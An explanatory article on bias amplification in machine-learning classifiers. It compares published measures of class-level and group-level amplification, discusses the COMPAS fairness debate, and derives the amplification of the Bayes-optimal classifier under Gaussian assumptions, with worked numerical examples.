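# Bias amplification in trained classifiers, and reducing it by removing features according to their influence

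## What bias amplification is, and what removing features means

Bias amplification is the tendency of a trained classifier to make predictions that are more lopsided than the data behind them. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. If 60% of emails are spam, both in the training data and among new emails from the same source, but the classifier marks 70% of the new emails as spam, it has amplified the bias by ten percentage points. Bias amplification can also concern people, as when a program that recognises activities in photographs links cooking to women more strongly than its training photographs do.

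Researchers first measured the effect in 2017, in image recognition. Others have since looked for it in recommender systems and in programs that caption images, according to *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025). One family of remedies looks for the features in a trained model that skew its predictions, and removes them.

### From features to an answer

Most classifiers work in two steps. They compute a score from the input, and they compare the score with a threshold. Above the threshold the answer is class 1, otherwise class 0. The score depends on features, which are measurable attributes of the input, such as the floor area and the age of a house in the textbook chapter *Linear Regression*. A linear model multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds up the products, and adds a constant b, the intercept:

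score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Logistic regression, a common linear classifier, then converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. A threshold of one half on the probability is the same as a threshold of zero on the score.

An invented model decides whether a photograph shows somebody painting, and it answers "painting" when its score is above zero. It has two yes-or-no features, whether a brush is visible (weight 2) and whether the scene is indoors (weight 0.5), and an intercept of −1. An indoor picture with a brush scores 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the model labels it "painting". An indoor picture without a brush scores −0.5, so the model labels it "not painting". If the weight on "indoors" rises from 0.5 to 1.2, the indoor picture without a brush scores 0.2, and the model labels every indoor picture "painting". The altered model gives too much weight to a weak feature. Being indoors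 carries some information about painting, but many people paint outdoors and many do other things indoors.

The weights come from training, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD takes one or a few examples at a time, compares the model's output with the true labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a linear model, the shift is the error times the feature's value times a small step size. If the output was too high, the weight of each feature that was present goes down, and so does the intercept. Because each step uses a small, noisy sample, the weights keep fluctuating around the best fit to the training data unless the step size shrinks. That fit is only an estimate of the best rule for the population, and a poor one when there are few examples.

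A convolutional network starts from pixels, not from features that a person chose or named. Its early layers slide small filters across the image, and later layers apply further filters to the results. Near the end, the network has turned the image into a list of numbers, each of which responds to some visual pattern. The final layer is a linear model that uses those numbers as its features. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018), the central paper on removing features to reduce bias amplification, relies on this split between a feature extractor and a linear final layer. In one of the paper's networks, the final layer uses 4,096 features.

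### One dataset, two kinds of amplification

An example dataset from *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) has 80 pictures, 40 of women and 40 of men. Thirty of the women and ten of the men are painting. The two classifiers in the table are invented.

| | Women labelled "painting" | Men labelled "painting" | All pictures labelled "painting" | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
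| True labels | 30 of 40 (75%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 50% | 50 points |
| Classifier X | 36 of 40 (90%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 50% | 80 points |
| Classifier Y | 36 of 40 (90%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 65% | 50 points |

Classifier Y predicts painting for 65% of the pictures when the true share is 50%. This is class-level amplification, which doesn't depend on who is in the picture. Classifier X gets the overall share right but widens the gap between women and men from 50 to 80 percentage points, which is group-level amplification. Either can occur without the other, so evidence that a remedy reduces one doesn't show that it reduces the other.

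Either kind of amplification requires errors that lean in one direction. Classifier Y wrongly labels some pictures as painting and may miss some real painters, but given the totals, the wrong labels must outnumber the misses by 12. A classifier that makes no errors does not amplify bias, as Wang and Russakovsky point out. In this respect, avoiding amplification is more compatible with accuracy than demographic parity is, a fairness standard that requires equal prediction rates across groups even where the true rates differ.

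A drawback of this measure is that it takes the data as the standard of correctness. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) state in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* that zero amplification does not mean unbiased predictions. A classifier that labelled 30 of the women and 10 of the men as painting would fully reproduce the link between women and painting and still score zero. For this reason, Wang and Russakovsky consider the measure less suitable for decisions about who gets a resource, where the pattern in past data may itself be in dispute.

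### The cooking example and what followed

The group-level version came first, in *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017). They studied imSitu, a collection of photographs labeled with an activity and its participants, including the "agent", the person doing the activity. They kept 212 activities that people perform, with roughly 60,000 images. In the training images of cooking, the agent is a man 33% of the time and a woman the rest. When the trained model labels new images as cooking, it predicts that the agent is a man only 16% of the time.

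The paper's abstract reports the same result in a form that is easy to misread. It describes cooking as "over 33% more likely" to involve women than men in the training data, and 68% more likely after training. These figures are gaps in percentage points, roughly 66 minus 33 and 84 minus 16. Women outnumber men about two to one in the data and about five to one in the predictions. Leino and colleagues quote these ratios correctly but conflate imSitu with MS-COCO, a separate image collection on which Zhao and colleagues ran a second experiment.

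The amplification for cooking, about 17 percentage points, was unusually large. The average across all the activities was 5 points, and fewer than half of them (45.75%) showed any amplification. Activities that already favoured one gender by at least 70 to 30 in the data had a higher average, 7.2 points. In the MS-COCO experiment, which tied 66 kinds of object to the gender of the people in the picture, the average was 3.6 points and about two thirds of the objects showed amplification. Gender here means man or woman as the annotators perceived it.

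The cooking figure also doesn't show which prediction was wrong. The model predicted both the activity and the gender of the agent, so it may have labelled male cooks as women, or labelled them correctly as men but given the wrong activity. Wang and Russakovsky made this objection to the 2017 measure in general, and their own measure separates the two errors.

Leino and colleagues, in a 2019 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, defined bias amplification differently, although they said they were using the term in the 2017 sense. Their definition compares the share of cases that a classifier assigns to class 1 with the share that belong there, and it does not involve social groups. A model that over-predicts "frog" when it sorts pictures of birds and frogs amplifies bias in their sense. The change made the problem simple enough to analyze mathematically, and it let them ask whether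 amplification can arise when the two classes are equally common in the data.

Group-level amplification is still a concern, and even a plain linear model can produce it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a test on the COMPAS data, a set of records of American criminal defendants often used in fairness research. Black people are 2.07 times as likely as white people to be in the high-risk class in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions of a logistic regression model trained on it. Amplification is also a current concern in automated scoring of pupils' work. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) defines it there as the gap between English-language learners and other pupils in the model's scores, minus the same gap in the labelled data.

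### Three meanings of "bias"

Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) call "bias" an overloaded term in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, and three of its meanings are easily confused in this subject.

Many textbooks and papers use "bias" for the intercept, the constant b in the formula above, which is learned in training like the weights. It can still cause lopsided predictions. If the intercept in the painting model rises from −1 to −0.4 and both weights stay the same, the model gives the indoor picture without a brush a score of 0.1 and classifies it as painting.

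In statistics, by contrast, *Biases*, a set of university course notes (Wong, 2022), defines the bias of an estimate as its average value over many possible datasets minus the true value. For example, an opinion survey that reaches people only through their workplaces misses the unemployed every time, so repeating it does not reduce the bias.

In "bias amplification", "bias" means skewed predictions. A single classifier may over-predict a class by chance, depending on the examples it was trained on. Leino and colleagues therefore call a learning method's bias "systematic" only if its amplification does not average out to zero over many training sets. This is the statistical bias of the predicted share of class 1 as an estimate of the true share.

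Two other uses of "bias" can cause confusion. "Inductive bias" is a learning method's preference for some functions over others. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) stress in *Bias in Machine Learning* that every learning method needs one, since infinitely many functions fit any finite dataset. Statisticians who study causation also use the term "bias amplification", but for a largely unrelated concept.

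### Removing a feature, and two meanings of "influence"

Removing a feature from a linear model means setting its weight to zero after training. In the painting example, if the weight on "indoors" is zero, the model classifies every case by the brush alone. Features are removed from a convolutional network the same way, by setting weights in the final layer to zero. The pixels don't change and the extractor still computes the same list of numbers, but some of those numbers no longer affect the output.

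Removing features according to their influence is quite different from deleting a sensitive column, such as race, from a table of loan applicants before training. That older approach often works poorly because other columns act as proxies for the deleted one. Hellström and colleagues give the area code as an example. The method of Leino and colleagues chooses features by their effect on the predictions, regardless of what they represent, and a network's internal features seldom represent anything as clearly defined as a column in a table.

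Influence measures that effect. The influence of a feature is the amount by which the model's output changes when the feature changes slightly, averaged over a chosen set of inputs. A feature's influence on a linear model's score is simply its weight. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) extended the measure to units inside a network. They looked for the unit in one layer that did most to make a network answer "sports car" over "convertible", and found one that responded to the car's hard top.

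Feature influence takes the trained model as given, while influence functions trace it back to its training examples. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this older statistical tool into modern machine learning. The method calculates how the fitted weights would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less, and uses the result to estimate, without retraining, what would happen if that example had never been in the data. In the painting case, feature influence would measure how strongly "indoors" raises the score, and an influence function would measure how much a particular photograph of a woman at an indoor easel had increased the weight on "indoors".

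Leino and colleagues use feature influence to choose which features to remove from the model. Other researchers use influence functions to choose which training examples to remove.

The 2019 paper argues that some class-level amplification is unavoidable, because when the features carry little information about the class, the most accurate rule favours the more common class. It argues that some amplification also comes from SGD, which gives too much weight to weak features when training data is limited. If more of those features point to one class than to the other, their errors add up in that direction. According to the paper, this second kind of amplification can be removed without any loss of accuracy.

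## Measuring the amplification

Leino and colleagues define class-level amplification, B, with a short formula:

B = E[h(x) − y]

Here x is an input, y is its true class (0 or 1), h(x) is the classifier's prediction (also 0 or 1), and E is the average over the population. The average of h(x) is the predicted share of class 1 and the average of y is the class prior p*, so B is the predicted share minus p*.

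For any one case, h(x) − y is +1 if the classifier wrongly answers 1 (a false positive), −1 if it wrongly answers 0 (a false negative), and 0 if it is right. Averaging over all cases gives

B = false positives as a share of all cases − false negatives as a share of all cases

B is the share of cases that are false positives minus the share that are false negatives. The error rate is the sum of these shares, so B can never exceed it in size. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of cases can over-predict a class by at most five percentage points. B can be much smaller than the error rate, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Anyone who knows B and the error rate can work out both shares. For a dataset on drug consumption, Leino and colleagues report an accuracy of 75.6% and a B of 0.12, which means that about 18% of the cases are false positives and 6% are false negatives.

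### How B can hide a group effect

The same identity holds within each social group, as *BRIDGE the Gap* shows for pupils' scores. Each group's B is its false-positive share minus its false-negative share. The overall B is the average of the groups' values, weighted by group size, while group-level amplification depends on the difference between those values. If a model over-predicts class 1 in one group and under-predicts it in another, the two shifts cancel in the overall B but widen the gap between the groups.

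B can be zero even when a model widens the gap between groups. For example, in one group of 100 people, 60 belong to class 1 and the model predicts class 1 for 75. In another group of 100, 40 belong to class 1 and the model predicts it for 25. The true and predicted totals are both 100, so B = 0. But the predicted rate is 0.15 too high in the first group and 0.15 too low in the second, which widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 50.

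*BRIDGE the Gap* measures amplification as the growth of the gap, which is 0.30 in this case. Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure averages the two shifts instead of adding them, which gives a group-level amplification of 0.15. Figures from different papers can therefore differ by a factor of two for identical predictions.

### The 2017 measure

The measure that Zhao, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2017 works on pairs of a group a (such as women) and a label t (such as cooking). In Wang and Russakovsky's notation, slightly simplified, it is

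score = (1/|T|) × the sum over all pairs of y(a,t) × Δ(a,t)

Δ(a,t) = P(Â = a | T̂ = t) − P(A = a | T = t)

y(a,t) = 1 if P(A = a | T = t) > 1/|A|, and 0 otherwise

|T| is the number of labels and |A| the number of groups. P(A = a | T = t) is the share of pictures with label t that show a member of group a. A hat marks a prediction, so P(Â = a | T̂ = t) is the same share among the model's own answers. Δ is the change from one to the other. The factor y is a switch, which admits a pair to the sum only if the group has more than an equal share of the label in the data.

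Women appear in more than half of the training pictures of cooking, so the switch is on for women and off for men, and Δ is the 17-point rise in women's share. The measure requires no true labels for the new pictures, as long as these resemble the training data.

One of three faults that Wang and Russakovsky found in the measure is that it covers only the groups positively linked to a label. Suppose that 40 of 50 people in one group and 10 of 50 in another have some label. A model that wrongly removes the label from the ten people in the second group scores 40/40 − 40/50 = 0.2. A model that wrongly gives the label to the ten people in the first group who lack it scores 50/60 − 40/50 = 0.033. Both models make ten errors, all of which exaggerate the existing link. With three or more groups, the score can be zero when a model exaggerates the link in two of them.

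The switch can also select the wrong group when the groups differ in size. Wang and Russakovsky give these counts:

| | Truly without the label | Truly with the label | Predicted to have the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group (90 people) | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Smaller group (30 people) | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Two thirds of the smaller group have the label, compared with one third of the larger group. The model exaggerates this difference by predicting the label for everyone in the smaller group and no one in the larger. But the larger group contains 30 of the 50 people who have the label, and because this is more than half, the measure treats the label as linked to that group. None of the 30 people predicted to have the label are in the larger group, so the score is 0/30 − 30/50 = −0.6, which looks like a strong reduction of bias.

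This happened with the MS-COCO photographs, where men outnumber women by about 2.5 to 1 and appear in 56% of the pictures with an oven. The 2017 measure therefore links ovens to men, although men are less common in oven pictures than in the collection as a whole. The trained model predicted men with ovens too rarely, which strengthened the link between ovens and women, but the measure recorded this as a decrease in bias of 0.10.

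The measure's last fault is that it can't separate errors about the group from errors about the label, which makes the cooking figure ambiguous. In MS-COCO, men appear in 70% of the keyboard pictures and in 83% of the cases where the model predicted a keyboard. The error lay in the gender predictions rather than in predicting keyboards too often for men. The model predicted keyboards in only 0.20% of the pictures of men, when the true figure was 0.32%. Among pictures that really contain a keyboard, it labelled 78% as showing a man. It also over-predicted men in general, at 75.6% of all pictures against a true 71.2%. This is class-level amplification of 4.4 points, which a different threshold can correct.

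### The directional measure

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement gives two scores. One covers the influence of the group on the predicted label (A→T), and the other the influence of the label on the predicted group (T→A). The arrows make no claim about causes. Both scores have the form

score = (1/(|A| × |T|)) × the sum over all pairs of ±Δ(a,t)

For A→T, Δ(a,t) = P(T̂ = t | A = a) − P(T = t | A = a)

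For T→A, Δ(a,t) = P(Â = a | T = t) − P(A = a | T = t)

Each Δ now combines one prediction with one true value. For A→T, Δ is the change in how often members of a group receive a label, with membership taken from the true values. The sign in front of Δ is plus if the group and the label occur together more often than they would by chance (P(A = a, T = t) > P(A = a) × P(T = t)), and minus otherwise. A positive Δ for a positively associated pair and a negative Δ for a negatively associated pair therefore both count as amplification.

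In the table above, the label's rate in the larger group falls from one third to zero. That group is negatively associated with the label, so the fall contributes +1/3. In the smaller group, the rate rises from two thirds to one, which also contributes +1/3. The average is +0.3333, whereas the older measure gave −0.6. The T→A score is zero because this model always predicts the group correctly. B is −0.17 for the same predictions because the model gives the label to 30 people when 50 have it.

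The directional measure has its own weakness. It can miss amplification when the data show no link between group and outcome. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, built such a case from the COMPAS records. They drew 874 people for each combination of race (Black or white) and outcome (arrested again within two years, or not), which made the rearrest rate 50% in both groups. A decision tree trained on these data predicted rearrest for 45.8% of the Black defendants and 34.5% of the white ones. The directional score is still zero because, with no link in the data, every pair gets the same sign, and the terms for "rearrested" and "not rearrested" cancel. The simple gap used in *BRIDGE the Gap* would rise by 11 points from the data to the predictions.

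Data can look balanced in this way and still contain a correlation that nobody labelled. If women and men appear equally often in cooking pictures but most of the people wearing hairnets are women, a model can associate hairnets with both women and cooking.

### Measures from 2022 onwards

Tokas and colleagues' own measure, also called DPA, uses predictability instead of counts. For the A→T direction, they train a small second model, the "attacker", to guess a person's label from the group alone. They do this once with the true labels and once with the classifier's predictions, and score how well the attacker guesses each time. DPA is the difference between the two scores divided by their sum, so it always lies between −1 and 1. Before the comparison, they randomly flip some true labels to make them as inaccurate as the predictions. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy could be mistaken for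 a difference in bias.

On the balanced COMPAS data DPA is 0.10, but it's doubtful how much of this concerns race. The decision tree predicted "not rearrested" for 60% of defendants overall, and for a majority in each group. An attacker that ignored race and always guessed "not rearrested" would be right for 60% of the predictions and 50% of the true labels. If attackers are scored by accuracy, this difference alone gives a DPA of about 0.09. DPA can therefore mix class-level with group-level amplification. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge a related limit with an example in which 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women are hired. The hiring rates are equal, but the data count as biased under DPA because more men than women are hired. They recommend the directional measure for such data.

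Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) looked at combinations of labels in *Men Also Do Laundry*. They point out that unloading and being indoors are each more common among men in the imSitu photographs, but unloading indoors is more common among women, because it usually involves laundry or dishes. To show that single-label measures can miss such patterns, they assigned images of handwritten digits to two groups and turned some corner pixels white. Each white corner was equally common in both groups, but 80% of the images with one particular pair of white corners were in one group. After training, that group's share in the predictions was 92%, but every single-label measure of amplification was zero.

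Their measure covers all combinations of labels and takes the absolute value of each Δ so that increases and decreases don't cancel out. On a balanced version of imSitu, the single-label T→A score averages 0.7 points with the signs kept and 11.9 points with absolute values.

Taking absolute values hides whether a model amplified a link or weakened it. On the full COMPAS data, for example, where the decision tree narrowed the racial gap in predicted rearrest, Tokas and colleagues found a directional A→T score of −0.038 and a multi-label score of +0.038. With absolute values, random variation also tends to raise the score, because a chance fall in a share that would otherwise have stayed the same adds as much as a chance rise. *Men Also Do Laundry* includes any combination that occurs at least once with a group in both the training and the test data, so some of the shares may be calculated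 from very few pictures.

Image captions need a different measure, because a caption can carry bias in words that no list of labels includes. An earlier measure, LIC, masks the gendered words in a caption and trains an attacker model to predict the person's gender from the rest. If the attacker does better on a model's captions than on human ones, the model has amplified the bias. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* extends this method with DBAC, which measures bias amplification in two directions. It masks gendered words for one direction and object words for the other, and adjusts for how often each object and gender occurs. People use a richer vocabulary than captioning models do, which would distort the comparison, so DBAC first replaces any human word that the model never uses with the closest word that it does use.

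The paper applied DBAC to 13 captioning models, ten of which had learned from the human captions used for comparison. All ten weakened the influence of gender on the objects mentioned, and eight of them strengthened the influence of objects on the gender mentioned. The paper also tested Equalizer, a method for reducing gender bias in captions. Equalizer slightly lowered the score for objects' influence on gender, from 0.27 to 0.26, but moved the score for gender's influence on objects from −0.44 to −0.09, undoing most of the reduction seen in the plain model. A measure that ignores the direction of influence would not separate these effects. DBAC still depends on a trained attacker and on word embeddings (numerical representations of word meaning) that can themselves be biased.

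Work from 2026 has mostly adapted these ideas to particular fields. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examines a language model for medical notes. It measures how the probability the model gives a word changes when the patient described is from a particular demographic group rather than a white man. It then compares this difference with the difference in how often the word occurs in real notes about the two groups. A result counts as amplification if the two differences go in opposite directions. The final metric is the proportion of statistically significant results that count as amplification, so it measures how often the model departs from its data but not by how much.

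### Choosing what to compare with

Every one of these measures needs a baseline, and the choice can decide the result. Wang and Russakovsky demonstrated this with FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks, by having it choose "he" or "she" in sentences about various occupations. They compared the same answers with three baselines:

| Baseline for each occupation | T→A amplification |
|---|---|
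| "He" and "she" equally likely | 0.137 ± 0.023 |
| Frequencies in English Wikipedia | 0.037 ± 0.031 |
| US labour statistics for 2016 | −0.125 ± 0.003 |

The model amplifies bias relative to an equal split and reduces it relative to the labour market. Wikipedia is part of the underlying model's training text, so of the three baselines it is the closest to the original idea of amplification. The comparison with labour statistics offers little reassurance, because the model favoured "he" overall and the resulting rises and falls across occupations partly cancelled in the average.

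For an ordinary classifier, the baseline is usually the proportion of each class in the training or test labels. These proportions match only if the two sets come from the same source. If 60% of the training emails and 50% of the test emails are spam, a classifier that marks 55% of the test emails as spam has under-predicted spam relative to the training data and over-predicted it relative to the test data. Leino and colleagues' definition avoids this ambiguity by assuming that both sets come from a single distribution.

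The measures also require different information. B requires true classes and predictions but no group labels, so it is easy to compute but cannot detect group effects. The A→T score requires each person's group label, although the classifier need not predict it. The T→A score applies only to a model that predicts the group. Wang and Russakovsky argue that few applications have a good reason to predict gender at all. A captioning program could write "person" instead of "man" or "woman", which would remove T→A amplification completely. They still want group labels for testing, ideally supplied by the people concerned, because measuring A→T amplification requires those labels.

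### Runs and intervals

Training involves chance, such as in the order of the examples, so two runs with the same accuracy can distribute their errors differently. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of image network, five times each, to judge from photographs of celebrities whether a person was young or had a big nose. Average precision, a measure of how well a model performs the task, ranked the three networks consistently. But the 95% confidence intervals for amplification overlapped, so the experiment couldn't establish which network amplified bias most. Amplification did change clearly with the ratio of typical to atypical examples in the training data.

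Published work often omitted such intervals. Wang and Russakovsky surveyed 48 recent fairness papers from prominent machine-learning conferences and found 25 that reported a fairness result without error bars. They argue that even a method with no random element needs error bars, because the test set is only a sample. They suggest resampling the test set or splitting the data into training and test sets in several ways.

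This sampling uncertainty follows from the identity that relates B to the two kinds of error. With error rate e and n independent test cases, the standard error of B is √((e − B²)/n). A classifier with an error rate of 15%, a B near zero and 1,000 test cases has a 95% interval of about ±2.4 percentage points, so an apparent amplification of two points could easily be due to chance.

Repeated runs on one training set also can't show whether a learning method's bias is systematic in Leino and colleagues' sense, because they define systematic bias by the average over many training sets. Five runs on the same examples show how much results vary with the randomness in training, but any quirks of those examples affect all five runs. Testing for systematic bias requires new samples, or at least different subsets of the existing data.

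### What a zero leaves open in the COMPAS scores

COMPAS is also the name of the tool that produced the risk scores in the defendants' records. It rates each defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten. Wang and Russakovsky compared these scores with recorded reoffending for two racial groups at a range of thresholds. Group-level amplification was close to zero at almost every threshold, but false-positive rates differed widely between the groups at every realistic threshold. An analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be misclassified as higher risk.

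The two findings are compatible because they are based on measures that use different totals. Amplification depends on false positives as a share of the whole group. The false-positive rate is their share among people who did not reoffend, so it is the chance that such a person is wrongly labelled high-risk. In the COMPAS data that Tokas and colleagues used, 56% of the Black defendants and 42% of the white ones were arrested again within two years. Suppose a classifier wrongly marks 15% of each group as future reoffenders and wrongly clears another 15%. The predicted shares match the true ones in both groups, so there is no amplification of either kind. But the false-positive rate is 15/44, or 34%, for Black defendants and 15/58, or 26%, for white defendants.

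Critics of ProPublica's comparison use much the same calculation to argue that unequal false-positive rates don't prove bias when the groups' reoffending rates differ. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* replies that the reoffending rates are uncertain, because there are reliable figures on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a model with zero amplification reproduces that difference in full.

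The same article found amplification in its own test on COMPAS data, which is consistent with the near-zero result because the two tests measured different things. The article took the COMPAS risk scores as the true labels and trained a new logistic regression model to predict them, while Wang and Russakovsky tested the scores themselves against later outcomes. The article also measured the ratio between Black and white high-risk rates, while Wang and Russakovsky measured differences, and a ratio can rise while the difference falls. If high-risk rates of 20% and 10% drop to 12% and 5%, the ratio rises from 2 to 2.4 and the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to seven.

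## Separating the amplification that accuracy requires from the rest

A classifier can over-predict the common class without any fault in its training. In an example from *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022), a set of photographs of female health workers has two nurses for every doctor, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. The most accurate rule is to answer "nurse" every time. This is right for two thirds of the pictures, but the predicted share of nurses is 100% when the true share is 67%, so B is 0.33. A rule that labeled a random two thirds of the pictures "nurse" would match the true share but be correct for only 5/9 (56%) of the pictures.

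Real features are usually informative about some cases and much less so about others. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) describes how a classifier gives cases with uninformative features a probability equal to the class's share in the training data, while some other cases get a confident answer whatever that share is. If class 1 makes up 75% of the data, every uninformative case gets a probability of about 0.75, so they all fall on the same side of the threshold. Leino and colleagues calculated how much amplification this produces in the best possible classifier for one idealised kind of data.

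### The formula and where it comes from

They assume that each feature follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) within each class, that the features are independent of one another within a class, and that a feature has the same spread in both classes. Only the averages differ. Write μ₀ⱼ and μ₁ⱼ for the average of feature j in class 0 and class 1, and σⱼ for its standard deviation. The class separation D is then

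D = √( sum over all features of (μ₁ⱼ − μ₀ⱼ)² / σⱼ² )

With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations between the two averages. The other ingredients are the class prior p*, which is at least 1/2, and

β = −log(p*/(1 − p*)) / D

where log is the natural logarithm. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Proposition 1 of the paper gives the class-level amplification of the Bayes-optimal classifier h*:

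B(h*) = 1 − p* − (1 − p*)Φ(β + D/2) − p*Φ(β − D/2)

The last term in the formula is the share of all cases that belong to class 1 but that the classifier assigns to class 0. The term before it is the share that belong to class 0 and that the classifier assigns to class 0. Their sum is the predicted share of class 0, and B is the true share, 1 − p*, minus that sum.

The proof has four steps.

1. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of class 1 for an input x. They equal log(p*/(1 − p*)) plus the logarithm of how much likelier x is in class 1 than in class 0. Because the spreads are equal, the squared terms cancel and the log-odds are a linear score. Feature j has the weight (μ₁ⱼ − μ₀ⱼ)/σⱼ², and the intercept contains log(p*/(1 − p*)).
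2. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is itself normal. The score therefore follows a bell curve in each class, with standard deviation D. Its average is log(p*/(1 − p*)) + D²/2 in class 1 and log(p*/(1 − p*)) − D²/2 in class 0.
3. The classifier answers 1 when the score is above zero. Dividing by D shows that this happens with probability 1 − Φ(β − D/2) in class 1 and 1 − Φ(β + D/2) in class 0.
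4. Weighting these two probabilities by p* and 1 − p* gives the predicted share of class 1. Subtracting p* gives the formula.

The class prior affects only the intercept, where it adds a constant to the score in favor of class 1. D determines how far the features can move the score from that constant. When D is small, the features rarely move it far enough to change the prediction. Even with a 55–45 split, the best classifier predicts class 1 in 98% of cases when D = 0.1.

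If p* = 1/2, the two classes are equally common. The logarithm is then zero, so β = 0, and because Φ(−D/2) = 1 − Φ(D/2), the formula reduces to B = 0 for every D. This corollary is important to the paper because it lets Leino and colleagues attribute any systematic amplification they find in balanced data of this kind to training.

However, the corollary depends on the classes having equal spreads. Suppose a single feature averages zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 in class 0 and 3 in class 1. The most accurate rule predicts class 1 when the feature is more than about 1.57 from zero. If the classes are equally common, this rule predicts class 1 in only 36% of cases, so B = −0.14. Amplification on a balanced real dataset is therefore good evidence of a training fault only if the features vary by similar amounts in both classes.

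### What it costs to force B to zero

With p* = 0.75 and D = 1, β is −1.10. The best classifier predicts class 1 in 89.0% of cases, so B = 0.14. False positives make up 18.1% of all cases and false negatives 4.1%, so its accuracy is 77.7%.

Raising the probability threshold from 0.50 to about 0.65 lowers the predicted share of class 1 to 75% and B to zero. This changes the prediction in 14% of cases. Predictions go from wrong to right in 5.8% of all cases and from right to wrong in 8.2%, so accuracy falls to 75.4%. Always predicting class 1 would give 75% accuracy, so the correction removes most of the accuracy gained from the features.

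No correction could reach B = 0 on these data with a loss smaller than 2.3 points. Tasche (2016) proves in *Does quantification without adjustments work?* that, among all classifiers with a given predicted share of class 1, one that puts a threshold on the true probability makes the fewest errors. This guarantee doesn't extend to real models, which have only estimated probabilities, so how well moving the threshold works for them has to be tested on real images.

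The price depends heavily on D, as these results for p* = 0.75 show:

| D | Cases predicted as class 1 | B | Accuracy | Accuracy after moving the threshold to B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 0.24 | 75.1% | 68.8% |
| 1 | 89.0% | 0.14 | 77.7% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 78.6% | 0.04 | 87.3% | 87.0% |

At D = 0.5, forcing B to zero makes the classifier worse than one that ignores the features altogether. At D = 2 it costs about a third of a point. (Tasche's own numerical example has this separation, with 25% of cases in the positive class, so it is the last row with the classes swapped.)

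### Four real datasets

Leino and colleagues tested the formula on four datasets from the UCI repository, a public machine-learning collection. They used Gaussian naive Bayes, a classifier that fits a bell curve to each feature in each class and treats the features as independent. They chose datasets that roughly satisfied this assumption and on which naive Bayes beat logistic regression. The paper reports p*, D, B and accuracy for each dataset. Putting its values of p* and D into the formula gives the predictions below.

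| Dataset | p* | D | B, formula | B, measured | Accuracy, formula | Accuracy, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 0.56 | 1.87 | 0.012 | 0.04 | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| Breast cancer | 0.63 | 1.81 | 0.028 | 0.02 | 82.7% | 94.2% |
| Drug consumption | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.165 | 0.12 | 79.0% | 75.6% |
| Pima diabetes | 0.66 | 1.15 | 0.088 | 0.08 | 74.7% | 79.9% |

Leino and colleagues call the correspondence approximate, which is fair for B. The formula separates the two datasets with little amplification from the two with more, and it comes close for Pima. But there are only four datasets, and the accuracy columns give some reason for doubt.

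On the breast cancer data, the classifier makes about a third of the errors that the formula predicts, so those data clearly don't fit the assumptions. The near match in B means little there, because an error rate of 5.8% would keep B below 0.06 anyway.

The drug consumption row has the largest amplification. Predicting "class 1" for everybody would be right 78% of the time, but the trained classifier is right only 75.6% of the time. It therefore can't be Bayes-optimal, so its B of 0.12 is not an example of amplification that accuracy requires. Dependent features may be part of the reason. According to *Probability calibration*, a documentation page for the scikit-learn software library, Gaussian naive Bayes tends to push probabilities towards 0 or 1 when features overlap, because it counts the same evidence more than once. Double counting gives the features too much weight relative to the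 class prior. That would lower both B and accuracy below the formula's values, as happened here, although nobody has tested this explanation on these data.

### The probabilities do not amplify

The optimal classifier's probabilities contain no class-level amplification. For each input, the classifier calculates the true probability of class 1 given the features. By the law of total probability, the average of these probabilities over the population equals p*, the overall probability of class 1. This holds even if the features are not normally distributed.

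In the example with p* = 0.75 and D = 1, the 89% of cases above the threshold have an average probability of 0.80, and the remaining 11% have an average of 0.375. The overall average is 0.89 × 0.80 + 0.11 × 0.375 = 0.75, which matches p*. Turning probabilities into answers replaces 0.80 with 1 and 0.375 with 0. The first change adds 0.18 to the predicted share and the second removes 0.04, so B is 0.14.

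Researchers who estimate class shares, such as the share of complaints in a pile of letters, know this problem well. The simplest method is called "classify and count", and *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) points out that it is rarely unbiased. Someone who needs only the overall share, and whose new cases come from the same source as the training data, can average the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its yes-or-no answers.

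### A check for logistic regression

A trained model's probabilities are only estimates, but logistic regression has a matching property that is easy to verify. Let qᵢ be the predicted probability of class 1 for training example i, and yᵢ its true class. Training minimises the log loss:

loss = −sum over all examples of [yᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)]

The derivative of this loss with respect to the intercept is the sum of (qᵢ − yᵢ). At the minimum the derivative is zero, so the qᵢ and the yᵢ have the same total. Therefore, in the training data, the average predicted probability equals the share of class 1.

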